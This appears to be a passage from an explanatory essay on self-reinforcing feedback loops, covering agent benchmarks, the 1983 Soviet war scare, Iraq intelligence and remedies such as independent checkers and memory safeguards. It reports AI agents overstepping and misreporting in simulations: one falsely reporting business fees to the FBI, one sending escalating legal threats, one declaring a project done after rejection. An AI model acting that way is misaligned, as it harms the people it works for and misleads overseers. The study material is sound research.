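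Some models pursue a goal for too long even when choosing between clearly stated offers. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players should abandon a goal when a sufficiently better offer comes along. People tend to stick with their current goal for too long, and GPT-5 did so even more.

### Following a dead end

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) invented small collections of documents and asked questions that an agent could answer only by following a chain of four documents. One question asked which organisation the curator of an invented event had founded. The chain through the event's delegation led to the answer, but the one through its organising committee did not.

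Before an agent started, Xiao and Yu filled its context with ten searches it appeared to have already made. In one version, all ten followed the dead end. In another, they were about the same length but concerned irrelevant documents. The agent then had 12 tool calls to find the answer. They counted the agent as having changed direction if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

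| Model | Changed direction after irrelevant searches | Changed direction after dead-end searches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 24% |

The comparison rules out the length of the history as an explanation for the difference. Ten failed searches should make an agent less likely to stay on the same path, but eight of the nine models were more likely to stay on it, and the ninth, MiniMax M2.5, showed no effect. The effect was small for most of the eight, and even Opus 5 changed direction 85% of the time.

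People over-commit partly to justify their own decisions. To test whether agents do too, Xiao and Yu described the same ten searches either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference between the two versions in any model, so self-justification seems an unlikely explanation. However, both versions presented the searches as a written summary instead of as past tool calls, so the comparison doesn't rule out that ownership mattered in the main experiment.

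Copying is a better candidate for explaining why an agent continues along a dead end. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models right after one of their tool calls failed. The models repeated the failed call word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the call was in their context. Most of the effect came from the call itself. The error message had little influence, though in one coding test it pushed the models slightly away from the failed program. An agent may therefore continue along a dead end because its context is full of examples of doing so, even if it doesn't predict that the path will succeed.

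*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) separates an agent's judgement from its behaviour more directly. Its agents correctly judged that a failing source was returning useless results, but they rarely stopped searching and answered, even after five such judgements. Forcing them to stop raised their success rate in most of the tests, though the improvement for Claude Sonnet 5 narrowly missed statistical significance. These agents failed to act on the right evidence, rather than mistaking their own activity for evidence that they needed to search more.

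### Spending the whole budget, or half of it

An agent with a limited budget also has to judge whether it can still finish. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models for this judgement during tasks. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget.

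*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their own abilities into programs that need little compute. Of 60 runs, 21 reached their token limit, and eight of those had not produced the required file. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. In one run, it noted that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of examples and used up the remaining tokens.

Agents can also stop too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which agents spent less than half their budget for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A general tendency to over-commit can't explain this early stopping. Agents seem to judge the value of further work badly, and they can overestimate or underestimate it.

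*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes a case closer to self-generated evidence, in which a large Qwen3.5 model ran a simulated company's finances. In the first month, it made an optimistic plan without checking the company's internal records. It then kept running forecasts for two years, which reinforced the plan, and put off raising money until the cash was almost gone. A forecast based on an unchecked assumption will tend to agree with a plan based on the same assumption, so rerunning it adds almost no evidence. The company's accounts could have contradicted both, but the agent almost never closed its books. In another run, GPT-5.4 failed in the opposite way, looking at the company only once, at the start, and taking no action until the money ran out.

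### The vending machine that was never restocked

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day to operate the machine, ordered products by email and told a second agent when to stock them. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218, but every model had runs that went badly wrong.

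Many of those runs began with the agent falsely believing that an order had arrived. An email gave the expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told the second agent to stock the products. They didn't arrive until later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. The first agent could have checked again that evening, but it often treated the error as a sign of some larger failure and spent its effort on that.

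In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. The simulation kept charging the daily fee. The agent believed it had closed the business, so it mistook each charge for theft and reported the charges to the FBI. Its only reason for thinking the charges were unauthorised was its own announcement.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake about a delivery. It checked its stock once, before the products arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed increasingly extreme legal threats every day until the fees had used up its funds. The products were available during this time, which it could have learned by checking its stock again but not from its own emails.

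These agents wasted effort and let the business run down, but they did not buy too much. Over-buying happened in Sonnet's most profitable run. When the machine ran low, the agent ordered more products instead of using those in storage. It treated the machine's low stock as evidence that the business needed more, and did not account for its earlier purchases. Knight Capital's router made much the same error when it failed to track its completed orders. The agent could still get a good result despite its error, because unsold products counted towards its final score.

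### What newer agents buy

The models in that first test are now old. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor, in which agents run the business for a simulated year and must cope with delayed deliveries and dishonest suppliers. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in a recent test, at $11,182. Newer models can keep such a business going for much longer, but a final balance doesn't measure how often they still misjudge their own orders.

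Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail in *AutoVend*, where agents managed 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Deliveries took three days, and each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. The researchers ran five models three times each and compared them with a simple program that based its orders on recent sales, current stock and pending deliveries.

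| Manager | Final net assets (yuan) | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 89% | 0.6% |
| Simple program | 211,000 | 65% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 61% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 82% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 32% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 42% | 0.6% |

In one Kimi K3 run, the agent placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. It needed some of them, but others had not sold at all during that period. It ordered another 80 units of one of the unsold products when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. The agent seems to have used its previous order as a guide to what it needed, although Shi and colleagues did not test why it repeated the list. They present the case as an illustration and don't claim it was typical.

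Over-buying was probably not the main reason most agents did badly. Little stock went to waste, although the waste figure leaves out unsold products that hadn't yet expired. Sonnet 5.5 left its machines empty on a quarter of machine-days, and both it and Kimi K3 often had suitable products in the warehouse while machines stood empty.

An agent's own decisions can also hide demand. The simulation reports what each machine sells, but not what customers wanted and couldn't find. An empty machine sells nothing, so an agent that reads low sales as low demand has a reason to leave it empty. Shi and colleagues did not test whether this caused the empty shelves. They could do so by giving some agents a record of sales lost to lack of stock and seeing whether those agents filled more machines.

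## Could such a loop contribute to a catastrophe?

The vending-machine agents lost only simulated money, but a government that treats its own suspicions as evidence could start a war. Some historians believe the Soviet Union came close to doing so in 1983.

### What Moscow asked its officers to find

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, describes the operation that the KGB and Soviet military intelligence then ran to detect any such preparations in time. They called it RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

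KGB stations abroad received lists of signs to look for. Some were military, such as unusual maintenance of nuclear missiles, but others could occur in any city in peacetime, such as a full government car park or a blood drive. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

Much of what we know about their replies comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015. None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken and that the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters.

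The station kept sending such reports. It passed on a story about a local blood donor campaign, and in March 1984 Moscow praised that report as especially interesting. The same month, the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable. KGB reports usually didn't name their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow might not have known that this one came from a newspaper. The reader also might not have known that the officers who sent it doubted there was any threat. The Advisory Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the leaders' fears produced more reports and the reports increased their fears.

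The appeal for blood donors was outside evidence, since it would have happened whatever Moscow believed. But Moscow had supplied the idea that such an appeal was a sign of war. When its officers reported the appeal under RYAN, Moscow could mistake its own suspicion for something they had found.

### How many alarms does peace produce?

Suppose ten stations each look for 20 signs, and in peacetime each sign has a 10% chance of appearing in any two weeks. Moscow will then receive about 20 alarming reports every two weeks even if nobody is planning an attack. If it gives each one a likelihood ratio of just 1.2 and treats them as independent, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of

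1.2²⁰ ≈ 38

A leader who started with a probability of one in a thousand would reach 4% after two weeks and 60% after four.

The mistake is to leave out the 180 signs that did not appear. With a ratio of 1.2, each sign has a 12% chance of appearing before an attack and a 10% chance otherwise, so its absence has a ratio of 0.88/0.90. The 180 absences multiply the odds of an attack by about 0.0175. Combined with the signs that did appear, they lower the odds by about a third.

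Moscow could have learned about the absences from the compulsory reports due every two weeks. But London often failed to send them, and Moscow praised stations that had found something.

### The number 45

The Advisory Board also describes a KGB computer model, in use from 1979, that combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data into one measure of Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984, the figure was 45. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received monthly updates.

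KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead. The model could estimate the size of the American lead, but it couldn't test that assumption. A fall to 45 was therefore information about Soviet weakness, not American plans. A leader who read it as a sign of a coming attack would have been relying on the analysts' original assumption.

The Advisory Board suspects that Soviet leaders trusted the model, partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But it says the model's influence on the Politburo is unclear, and it found no military plans tied to the results.

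### Did the loop nearly start a war?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet forces responded by putting aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and stopping ordinary flights for about a week. The Advisory Board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

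The National Security Archive (2015), a research organisation that spent 12 years trying to get the review released, says it shows that the war scare was real. At the time, American intelligence mostly disagreed. In a December 1983 analysis, also published by the Archive, the CIA argued that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon.

The historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that no near-disaster took place. RYAN was still largely a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about it had yet to be made, and officials did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. (Miles is describing a system for weighing reports from the stations, which may not be the same as the model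 of Soviet strength.)

Miles also found no sign that Able Archer reached the Politburo, whose next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters. He dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes. Leaders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have ended it then. The Advisory Board says only that the alert seemed to be over by 11 November.

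The history of the scare also involves double counting. The claim that Able Archer nearly led to war comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. Miles identifies four books that give versions of Gordievsky's recollections, and many later authors relied on them. Unless they add other evidence, all of these accounts together count as one report. Gordievsky was probably also an important source for the Advisory Board's description of the London station.

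The military alert is separate evidence, because American intelligence detected it at the time. Miles accepts that it happened but considers it a normal response to a large NATO exercise. His own evidence has gaps, since the KGB's archives remain closed and many of the denials come from former Soviet officials speaking years later.

There is fairly good evidence that stations sent reports they doubted, and Miles himself cites Gordievsky's statement that they had to. But there is little evidence that those reports brought the leadership close to launching missiles. The clearest examples of the cycle date from March 1984, four months after Able Archer. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to be afraid, since they remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941 and American ships and aircraft were operating close to their borders.

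The fear also faded while the KGB was still asking for reports. By the middle of 1984, its officers sensed less urgency in Moscow, and early in 1985 a senior officer answered a question about RYAN with an expletive. The Advisory Board thinks the fear probably faded mainly because the expected attack had not come. If the reports had been driving the fear with a loop gain above 1, the fear should have kept growing.

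### When each side answers the other's alert

A country that puts its forces on alert can mistake the other side's response for independent evidence of a threat. Suppose the Soviet Union puts its bombers on alert, the United States sees this and does the same, and Moscow then treats the American alert as a sign that Washington had been planning to attack all along. The American alert is real and increases the danger, but it was caused by Moscow's own alert.

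As with the two booksellers on Amazon, the loop gain is the product of the two sides' responses. If each side answers with an alert 80% as large as the other's, the gain is 0.64 and the alerts shrink, but at 120% the gain is 1.44 and they grow.

In November 1983, the United States barely responded to the Soviet alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces to match it. The Advisory Board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet activity might mean.

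### Iraq and the missing uncertainty

A CrimeReads article about Gordievsky compares RYAN to the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, on the grounds that in both cases intelligence services found what their leaders already believed. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on Iraq described a more specific failure, which it called layering. In several important places, analysts had based new assessments on earlier ones without carrying the earlier uncertainty forward.

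Suppose one analyst is 80% sure that a truck belongs to a chemical weapons unit. A second is 80% sure that, if it does, the site it visits stores chemical weapons. A third is 80% sure that, if the site does, production has restarted. The probability that all three are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

If each analyst treats the previous conclusion as a fact, the last one will report 80%.

Layering can happen without a feedback loop, because the last conclusion doesn't have to return to the first analyst. A presidential commission that reported in 2005 described a case closer to self-generated evidence. Analysts had seen more activity in satellite pictures of suspected chemical weapons sites, but the increase may have come from the United States photographing those sites more often. The police department in the urn model made the same mistake when it sent more patrols to an area and treated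 the additional crime they found as evidence that the area had more crime.

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of such weapons. How much the intelligence influenced the decision is disputed, since the government was already considering an invasion before analysts wrote the main estimate in 2002. Iraq therefore shows that errors of this kind can reach the highest level of government uncorrected, but not that they caused the war.

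### What makes the harm large

A system is more dangerous if it can act on its own conclusions, because that removes the people who might have refused to act on them. The KGB officers in London could not launch nuclear weapons, and probably no more than three Soviet politicians could authorise their use. The analysts who wrote about Iraq had no power to invade it either, but a system without authority can still do great harm if the people with authority rely on its conclusions.

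Speed has a less direct effect, mainly by reducing the time in which outside evidence can arrive. In most cases of surprise attack, Soviet leaders would have had at most ten minutes to decide what to do. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. According to Miles, the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, immediately dismissed the alarm as false, and his superiors in Moscow accepted his judgment. Even a very short deadline therefore doesn't guarantee a disaster, and a disaster can happen without one, since the errors about Iraq went uncorrected for months.

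Some mistakes can be undone. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades on the evening of the Flash Crash, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. An irreversible mistake doesn't always lead to a larger one. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that the military had taken for a spy plane, killing all 269 people on board. The Politburo met the next day to discuss the consequences, and in November it decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace.

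When many organisations use the same system, they can all make the same mistake and then take their agreement for confirmation. Moscow gave its allies the RYAN requirements too, so matching reports from Prague and East Berlin would not have been independent. But the allies also had their own sources. East German and Czechoslovak military intelligence both recognised Able Archer as an exercise, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Even a single user can cause great harm if it controls nuclear weapons. Sharing a system matters more when each mistake is small but thousands of firms make it on the same day, such as approving a bad loan.

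In 1983, outside evidence was available in time. Soviet officers listened to NATO's hourly test of the communications it would use to order a nuclear strike, and they believed they would recognise a real order. But such evidence helps only if somebody accepts it. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no weapons stockpiles when the invasion began.

Given these counterexamples, the only requirement common to every case is that someone who can do great damage acts before outside evidence changes their mind. Authority, speed and irreversibility each make this easier, but none is enough alone.

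### Do natural limits prevent it?

Something limited the damage from most of the loops in other fields. The mutual fund company's program ran out of contracts to sell, the police department had a fixed number of officers, and somebody eventually noticed the $23 million book. RYAN was limited by the doubts of the people who worked on it. Most future loops will probably also run out of money or capacity, or someone will stop them.

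A loop can cause harm before it levels off. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that an enemy is about to attack, and it would strike first at 20%. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise the probability to 7.5%. If the report keeps returning with a loop gain of 0.5, it eventually counts as much as two independent reports, and the probability passes the 20% threshold before levelling off at 25%.

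A country with thousands of nuclear warheads already has the means to cause a catastrophe, so limited capacity is no reassurance either. Doubt is a more promising safeguard, but it has to reach the person who decides. Petrov acted on his own judgement and told his superiors that the alarm was false. The officers in London complained to their chief, but their reports to Moscow left out their doubts.

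### From intelligence officers to AI

An AI system that helps a government assess threats could reproduce several parts of RYAN. It might label an ambiguous troop movement as a possible preparation for war, save that assessment, and retrieve it as background for the next one. If several ministries used the same model, their agreement would add little evidence. The system might also leave its uncertainty out of a short summary, as the Iraq analysts did, and it might not have the kind of doubts the London officers had.

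This is an argument rather than a finding, though its parts have some experimental support. Agents repeat false records from their own memory, and models become more confident when they see their own earlier answers. But those experiments used invented companies and questions about the latitude of cities, so they don't show whether the same errors would survive in a ministry with its own sources, rival advisers and officials who know what is at stake.

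A crisis simulation could test part of this. One group of AI advisers would receive briefings that included their own earlier forecasts without labels, and another group would receive briefings of the same length without those forecasts. Nothing else in the simulated world would differ, so if the first group became more confident of an attack than the second and recommended stronger action, their own forecasts would be the cause. To measure the loop between two countries, the experimenters could add a small false alert on one side and record how large it was after the other side responded.

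## What breaks the loop?

An error can return as evidence only if something approves it, a store keeps it, and the system reads it, accepts it as true and acts on it. A remedy can break the loop at any of these steps. Checks, changes to the store and better inference are meant to correct the error, whereas limits on action only restrict what the system can do because of it.

### A checker with the same blind spot

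A second model can check each answer before an agent saves it, but the check is less useful if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI office assistant reads the payment term on a blurred invoice as 60 days instead of 30. A more capable model that looks at the same scan may misread it the same way, in which case its approval adds no evidence. A clerk who phones the supplier can make mistakes too, but the blur won't cause them. The clerk's check has error independence, meaning that its mistakes are uncorrelated with those it should catch.

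Asadolahi and colleagues compared several checks on factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded itself. They measured how closely each check's scores matched the truth and how closely its errors matched those in Haiku's grades, then used each check to lower suspicious grades. Before correction, the grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Check | Its errors' correlation with Haiku's errors | Its scores' correlation with the truth | Corrected grades' correlation with the truth |
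|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku answers again | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as a hostile judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Comparison with retrieved documents | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The two larger GPT models matched the truth better than the smallest one, but their errors were also more like Haiku's, and they improved the grades only slightly. Even when all three GPT models agreed, they were right just 21% of the time. Comparing answers with documents worked far better. It lowered the grades of 123 of the 144 answers that Haiku had approved, but none of the 15 that were correct. Lowering 123 grades at random would have lowered about 13 of those 15.

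These questions were hard, so models with similar gaps in their knowledge were unlikely to do well as judges. A second model might be more useful on easier material. Some of the correlation between errors is also automatic, because a grader can only err by overrating a wrong answer or underrating a right one. Looking things up requires a search for each record, and the agent may find a page that repeats a model's earlier claim.

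### Why a better judge may not help

Suppose that whenever the agent overrates an answer by one point, the judge tends to overrate it by β points. The judge also makes other errors, unrelated to the agent's. Let v be the variance of those other errors divided by the variance of the agent's errors. If the system moves the agent's grades part of the way towards the judge's, Asadolahi and colleagues' proof implies that the largest share of the agent's error variance it can remove is

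(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + v)

When v = 1, a judge whose errors are independent of the agent's (β = 0) can remove half of the variance. That share falls to 20% at β = 0.5 and to 4% at β = 0.8. A more careful judge might cut the variance of its unrelated errors to a quarter, but at β = 0.8 that raises the share only to 14%. If β is 1 or more, this kind of correction cannot reduce the variance.

Using several judges runs into the same difficulty. By the formula for partly dependent reports, k judges whose errors have correlation ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. For five judges and a correlation of 0.8, that is

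5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

More judges barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a lower correlation, about 0.21, and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Choosing judges from different model families, or with different prompts or training seeds, did not remove their shared errors.

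*RoPoLL* (2026) reported higher correlations between judges, at 0.49 on two sets of questions and 0.71 on a third. A panel of any size would therefore be worth at most about two independent judges, or 1.4 on the third set. The third set used GPT-4's annotations as the reference answers, which may be why the judges were so closely correlated there.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that judges share errors, since judges who are usually right will also agree. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which studies repeated judgements by the same model, calculates the correlation separately for right and wrong answers. Pooling the answers made two reasoning models seem much more dependent on their own earlier judgements than other models were, but this difference disappeared when the correlations were calculated separately. The formula also has a narrower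 meaning than "worth 1.2 judges" suggests. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it directly describes the variance of the judges' average error only if all the judges' errors have the same variance.

For an agent's memory, it matters more whether the judges share the agent's mistakes than whether they share each other's. Five judges could be fairly independent of one another and still all misread the blurred invoice.

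### Catching bad records without knowing the answer

Asadolahi and colleagues also needed a check for their agent that wrote database queries. Nobody would have the right answers in normal use, so their software looked for signs of trouble. It flagged queries that crashed, ran too long or gave different results when run twice. It also flagged queries that returned nothing when the question should have had an answer, and queries that searched for a name missing from the question, which the agent might have copied from an old record. The software changed the grade on a flagged query's record from right to wrong and left the record's content unchanged.

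This correction raised the agent's accuracy to 56.9%, compared with 54.0% when it used its own grades and 52.4% without any memory. The gain over self-grading amounts to about 45 of the 1,534 questions. It was 1.9 points with the questions in one order and 3.9 points in another. The correction needed no extra calls to a language model, only a second run of each query.

About 90% of the flagged records really were wrong, compared with 46% of all records. Lowering a grade helps on average if the probability that the flagged record is wrong is greater than

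h / (g + h)

where g is the benefit of lowering a wrong record's grade and h is the harm of lowering a right one's. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If losing a good record does three times as much harm as removing a bad one does good, it is 75%. The check can therefore be worthwhile even though it misses many errors. A query that runs smoothly and returns a believable wrong number will still get through.

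### Early evidence and late evidence

Clearing old replies from a model's context and keeping the original data in a training set both change what the system has stored. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of protecting a memory store, using agents that answered questions about invented companies.

In one test, they added true records to stores that had started with nine false records out of ten. Every store received the same number of true records over 150 rounds, but some received them at the start, some at regular intervals and some at the end. These are the percentages of runs that ended in capture, with most of the store's records false:

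| True records added | At the start | At regular intervals | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Without any added records, 47% of the runs ended in capture, so 45 true records at the end made no difference to the rate.

The size of the store explains part of this. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding the same 15 to a store of 145 lowers the false share by less than a tenth of its value. Early records also have time to influence what the agent writes next.

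Each percentage in the table comes from only 15 runs, so one run changes it by nearly seven points. The 47% was also unrepresentative, since 79% of the runs in the larger set without outside evidence ended in capture. Chen and colleagues later ran 1,980 more trials with 45, 75 or 120 true records. Early evidence again worked best and late evidence worst at each number, though the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

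Outside evidence is easiest to use early when the owner of the store knows which facts will matter. The experiment had only one fact to protect, but an office assistant may save thousands of facts, and checking them all in advance could take more work than correcting a few later.

### A filter that protects the majority

Another test used a consistency filter, which saved an answer only if it agreed with most of the records the agent had just read. The filter helped or did no harm when one record in ten was false, but when nine in ten were false, it gave the falsehood an advantage that no model could overcome.

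A store with nine false records and one true one can supply at most one true record among the eight that the agent reads. If the agent writes a true record anyway, a filter that rejects records for disagreeing with the majority will reject it, so the number of true records never rises. In runs with three of the models, the average final share of false records was 73%, 75% and 93% without the filter, and above 99% for all three with it.

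Filters like this assume that true records agree with each other and false ones don't. But when an agent writes its own records, false ones can agree because the agent copied one from another. Chen and colleagues warn that they tested the simplest possible filter. The problem might not affect more elaborate systems, which also consider how recent or useful a record is, or keep different kinds of record apart.

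### What a label can tell the reader

Chen and colleagues labeled each record with its origin so that the model could give less weight to what it had written itself. When most of the store was false, the labels reduced capture in only two of the five models, though the researchers had expected them to help. One model's rate of copying falsehoods fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%.

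The labels correctly showed where each record came from, but origin was a poor guide to truth because the agent's own records were right about as often as those it had read. Labels helped when they did track truth. The researchers compared truthful, random and misleading labels, and results worsened in that order for all five models. Random labels were also harmful, with results closer to those from misleading labels than to those from truthful ones. Two other sets of partly misleading labels did not fit this order, so more accurate labels don't always give better results.

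Provenance labels can stop a model from growing more confident by counting its own copies as new evidence, but they can't correct a falsehood that was there from the start. Suppose a model uses the labels to exclude everything it wrote itself. It is still left with the ten original records, nine of which are false, and it needs outside evidence to correct them.

The remaining test replaced one of the eight records with a line containing the agent's previous answer. When few records were false, the line helped or made no difference for four of the five models, though this result was weaker in one of the three sets of runs. The test was inconclusive when most records were false.

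### Keep the logs, discard the rules

Another approach is to change what the agent saves. Wang and colleagues designed a memory called Anti-Persistence, which keeps logs of what the agent did and what happened but throws away the rules the agent infers from them.

Before each task, the agent retrieves logs of similar tasks. It can use them directly or turn them into temporary advice, which can be a pattern to imitate, a broader plan, or a warning drawn from failures. The software chooses among these options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a penalty for extra model calls. After the task, the software deletes the advice and saves only the log and the result.

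Over nine combinations of model and task, Anti-Persistence had an average success rate of 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that kept the same kind of logs without this method of choosing advice. It also had the lowest average cost in model calls among the designs tested. It came first in seven of the nine combinations. Both losses were with Google's Gemma 4:

| Task with Gemma 4 | Anti-Persistence | Best alternative |
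|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 97.3% | 98.0%, written reflections on past attempts |
| Science experiments | 54.1% | 56.3%, logs and saved rules together |

Neither loss is clearly larger than the variation between runs, but the same is true of one of the wins, a one-point lead for Llama 4 Scout in online shopping. The average also doesn't separate the effect of discarding rules from that of the design's new way of choosing advice. Better evidence comes from the separate comparison in which agents did better every time they discarded a rule after one task instead of saving it.

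The agent has to work out its advice afresh for each task, so it can't build directly on a good rule. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that bad advice can return through the logs after it is deleted. The design relies on logged results to expose bad advice, so it should work less well where nobody reports whether a task succeeded.

### Can a system discount its own actions?

A system could also leave its records as they are and draw better conclusions from them. In the box game, that means treating the choice of box as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues stress that this requires knowing what causes what, which a system can't learn from records of choices and results alone.

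Suppose a long record of games shows that the player always chose the box with the prize, out of two boxes. The player may be an expert who knew where the prize was, or a helper may have put the prize in whichever box the player chose. More games of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, but a few random choices would, because about half of them would lose if there were no helper.

A system that knows the causal structure can use Thompson sampling. It picks one possible arrangement at random, in proportion to its estimated probability, and acts as the expert would if that arrangement were real. A player who imagines the prize in box 1 opens box 1, but still gives it a probability of one half until the result is known. In standard reinforcement learning, the programmer avoids the error by keeping the agent's choices outside the model of the world, so the agent has no model of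 what caused them and can't infer anything from them.

The mistake can come back if someone gives a model a result to aim for. A model trained on records of games may treat "this game ends with a prize" as evidence about the game, and infer favourable circumstances that nobody has checked. But a person chose that goal, so it is no better as evidence than the player's choice of box.

Ortega and colleagues show that developers can train a model to treat its own actions as interventions. This requires a counterfactual training signal, in which the model acts and an expert then supplies the action he or she would have taken in the same position. Recordings of experts acting on their own are easier to collect, but they teach the model to treat every action as if an expert had chosen it.

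A system may be unable to correct for the effect of its actions on its evidence, even if its developers understand the feedback loop. It may fail to identify its own output once someone else has republished it, or lack a measure of how much its actions changed what it observes. The police department in the urn model knew exactly how it had divided its patrols, but a trading program doesn't have an equivalent figure for its effect on other traders.

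The program that sold 9% of the volume in 2010 could at least have left its own sales out of its count of that volume. In the simple model where each contract it sells sets off m further trades, this would lower the loop gain from 0.09 × (1 + m) to 0.09 × m. With ten further trades, the gain falls from 0.99 to 0.90, and the total sales from one extra contract fall from 100 to 10. But with twelve further trades, the gain is still 1.08 after the correction, so each round of sales is larger than the last.

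To remove the resales too, the program would need an estimate of which trades would have happened without it. It could get one by varying its selling speed at random and measuring how volume responds. That would delay some sales and rush others at a bad price, and an estimate from a calm morning could be badly wrong by the afternoon.

### Limits on how much a system can do

Limits on action work even if nobody has found the error. A position limit, for example, caps how much of something a trader may hold. Suppose a program buys 100 contracts, treats the resulting price rise as evidence of demand from other buyers, and buys 10% more in each round than in the last. It would own more than 116,000 contracts after 50 rounds, but a limit of 2,000 would stop it in the twelfth.

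The limit doesn't directly change the program's estimate of how much other people want the contracts, so if its owner sells 500 of them, it will buy 500 more. The limit does end the price rises that the program was causing, so the estimate may fall if the program treats a flat price as evidence of weaker demand. But a program that only waits for room to buy will never correct itself. A similar cap would also have stopped Knight Capital's router sooner.

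A position limit blocks good trades along with bad ones, because it applies regardless of the reason for a trade. It also applies to each trader separately, so fifty firms using the same program can each stay within their limits while together buying 100,000 contracts.

Retry limits do the same job for overloaded computers. A limit of three attempts per request was not enough for the server described earlier, which could handle 1,000 attempts a second but received up to 2,100 for 700 new requests. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, recommends that a client also stop retrying once retries make up 10% of what it sends. The server then gets at most about 780 attempts a second and can recover from any brief fault. The same limit would protect it with up to 900 new requests a second.

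Even with a limit on retries, attempts multiply when several layers of software retry the same request. If three layers each try up to four times, one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts at the bottom. The book therefore advises engineers to retry at only one layer.

The 10% limit prevents retry storms, but it also blocks useful retries when requests really are getting lost. Suppose a faulty network loses 30% of all messages at random. With three attempts for each request, only 2.7% of requests fail. Under the limit, clients can retry only about 11 of every 30 failed requests, and 22% of all requests fail. A client can't exempt lost requests from the limit because it can't distinguish them from requests whose answers are late.

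### Refusing some of the work

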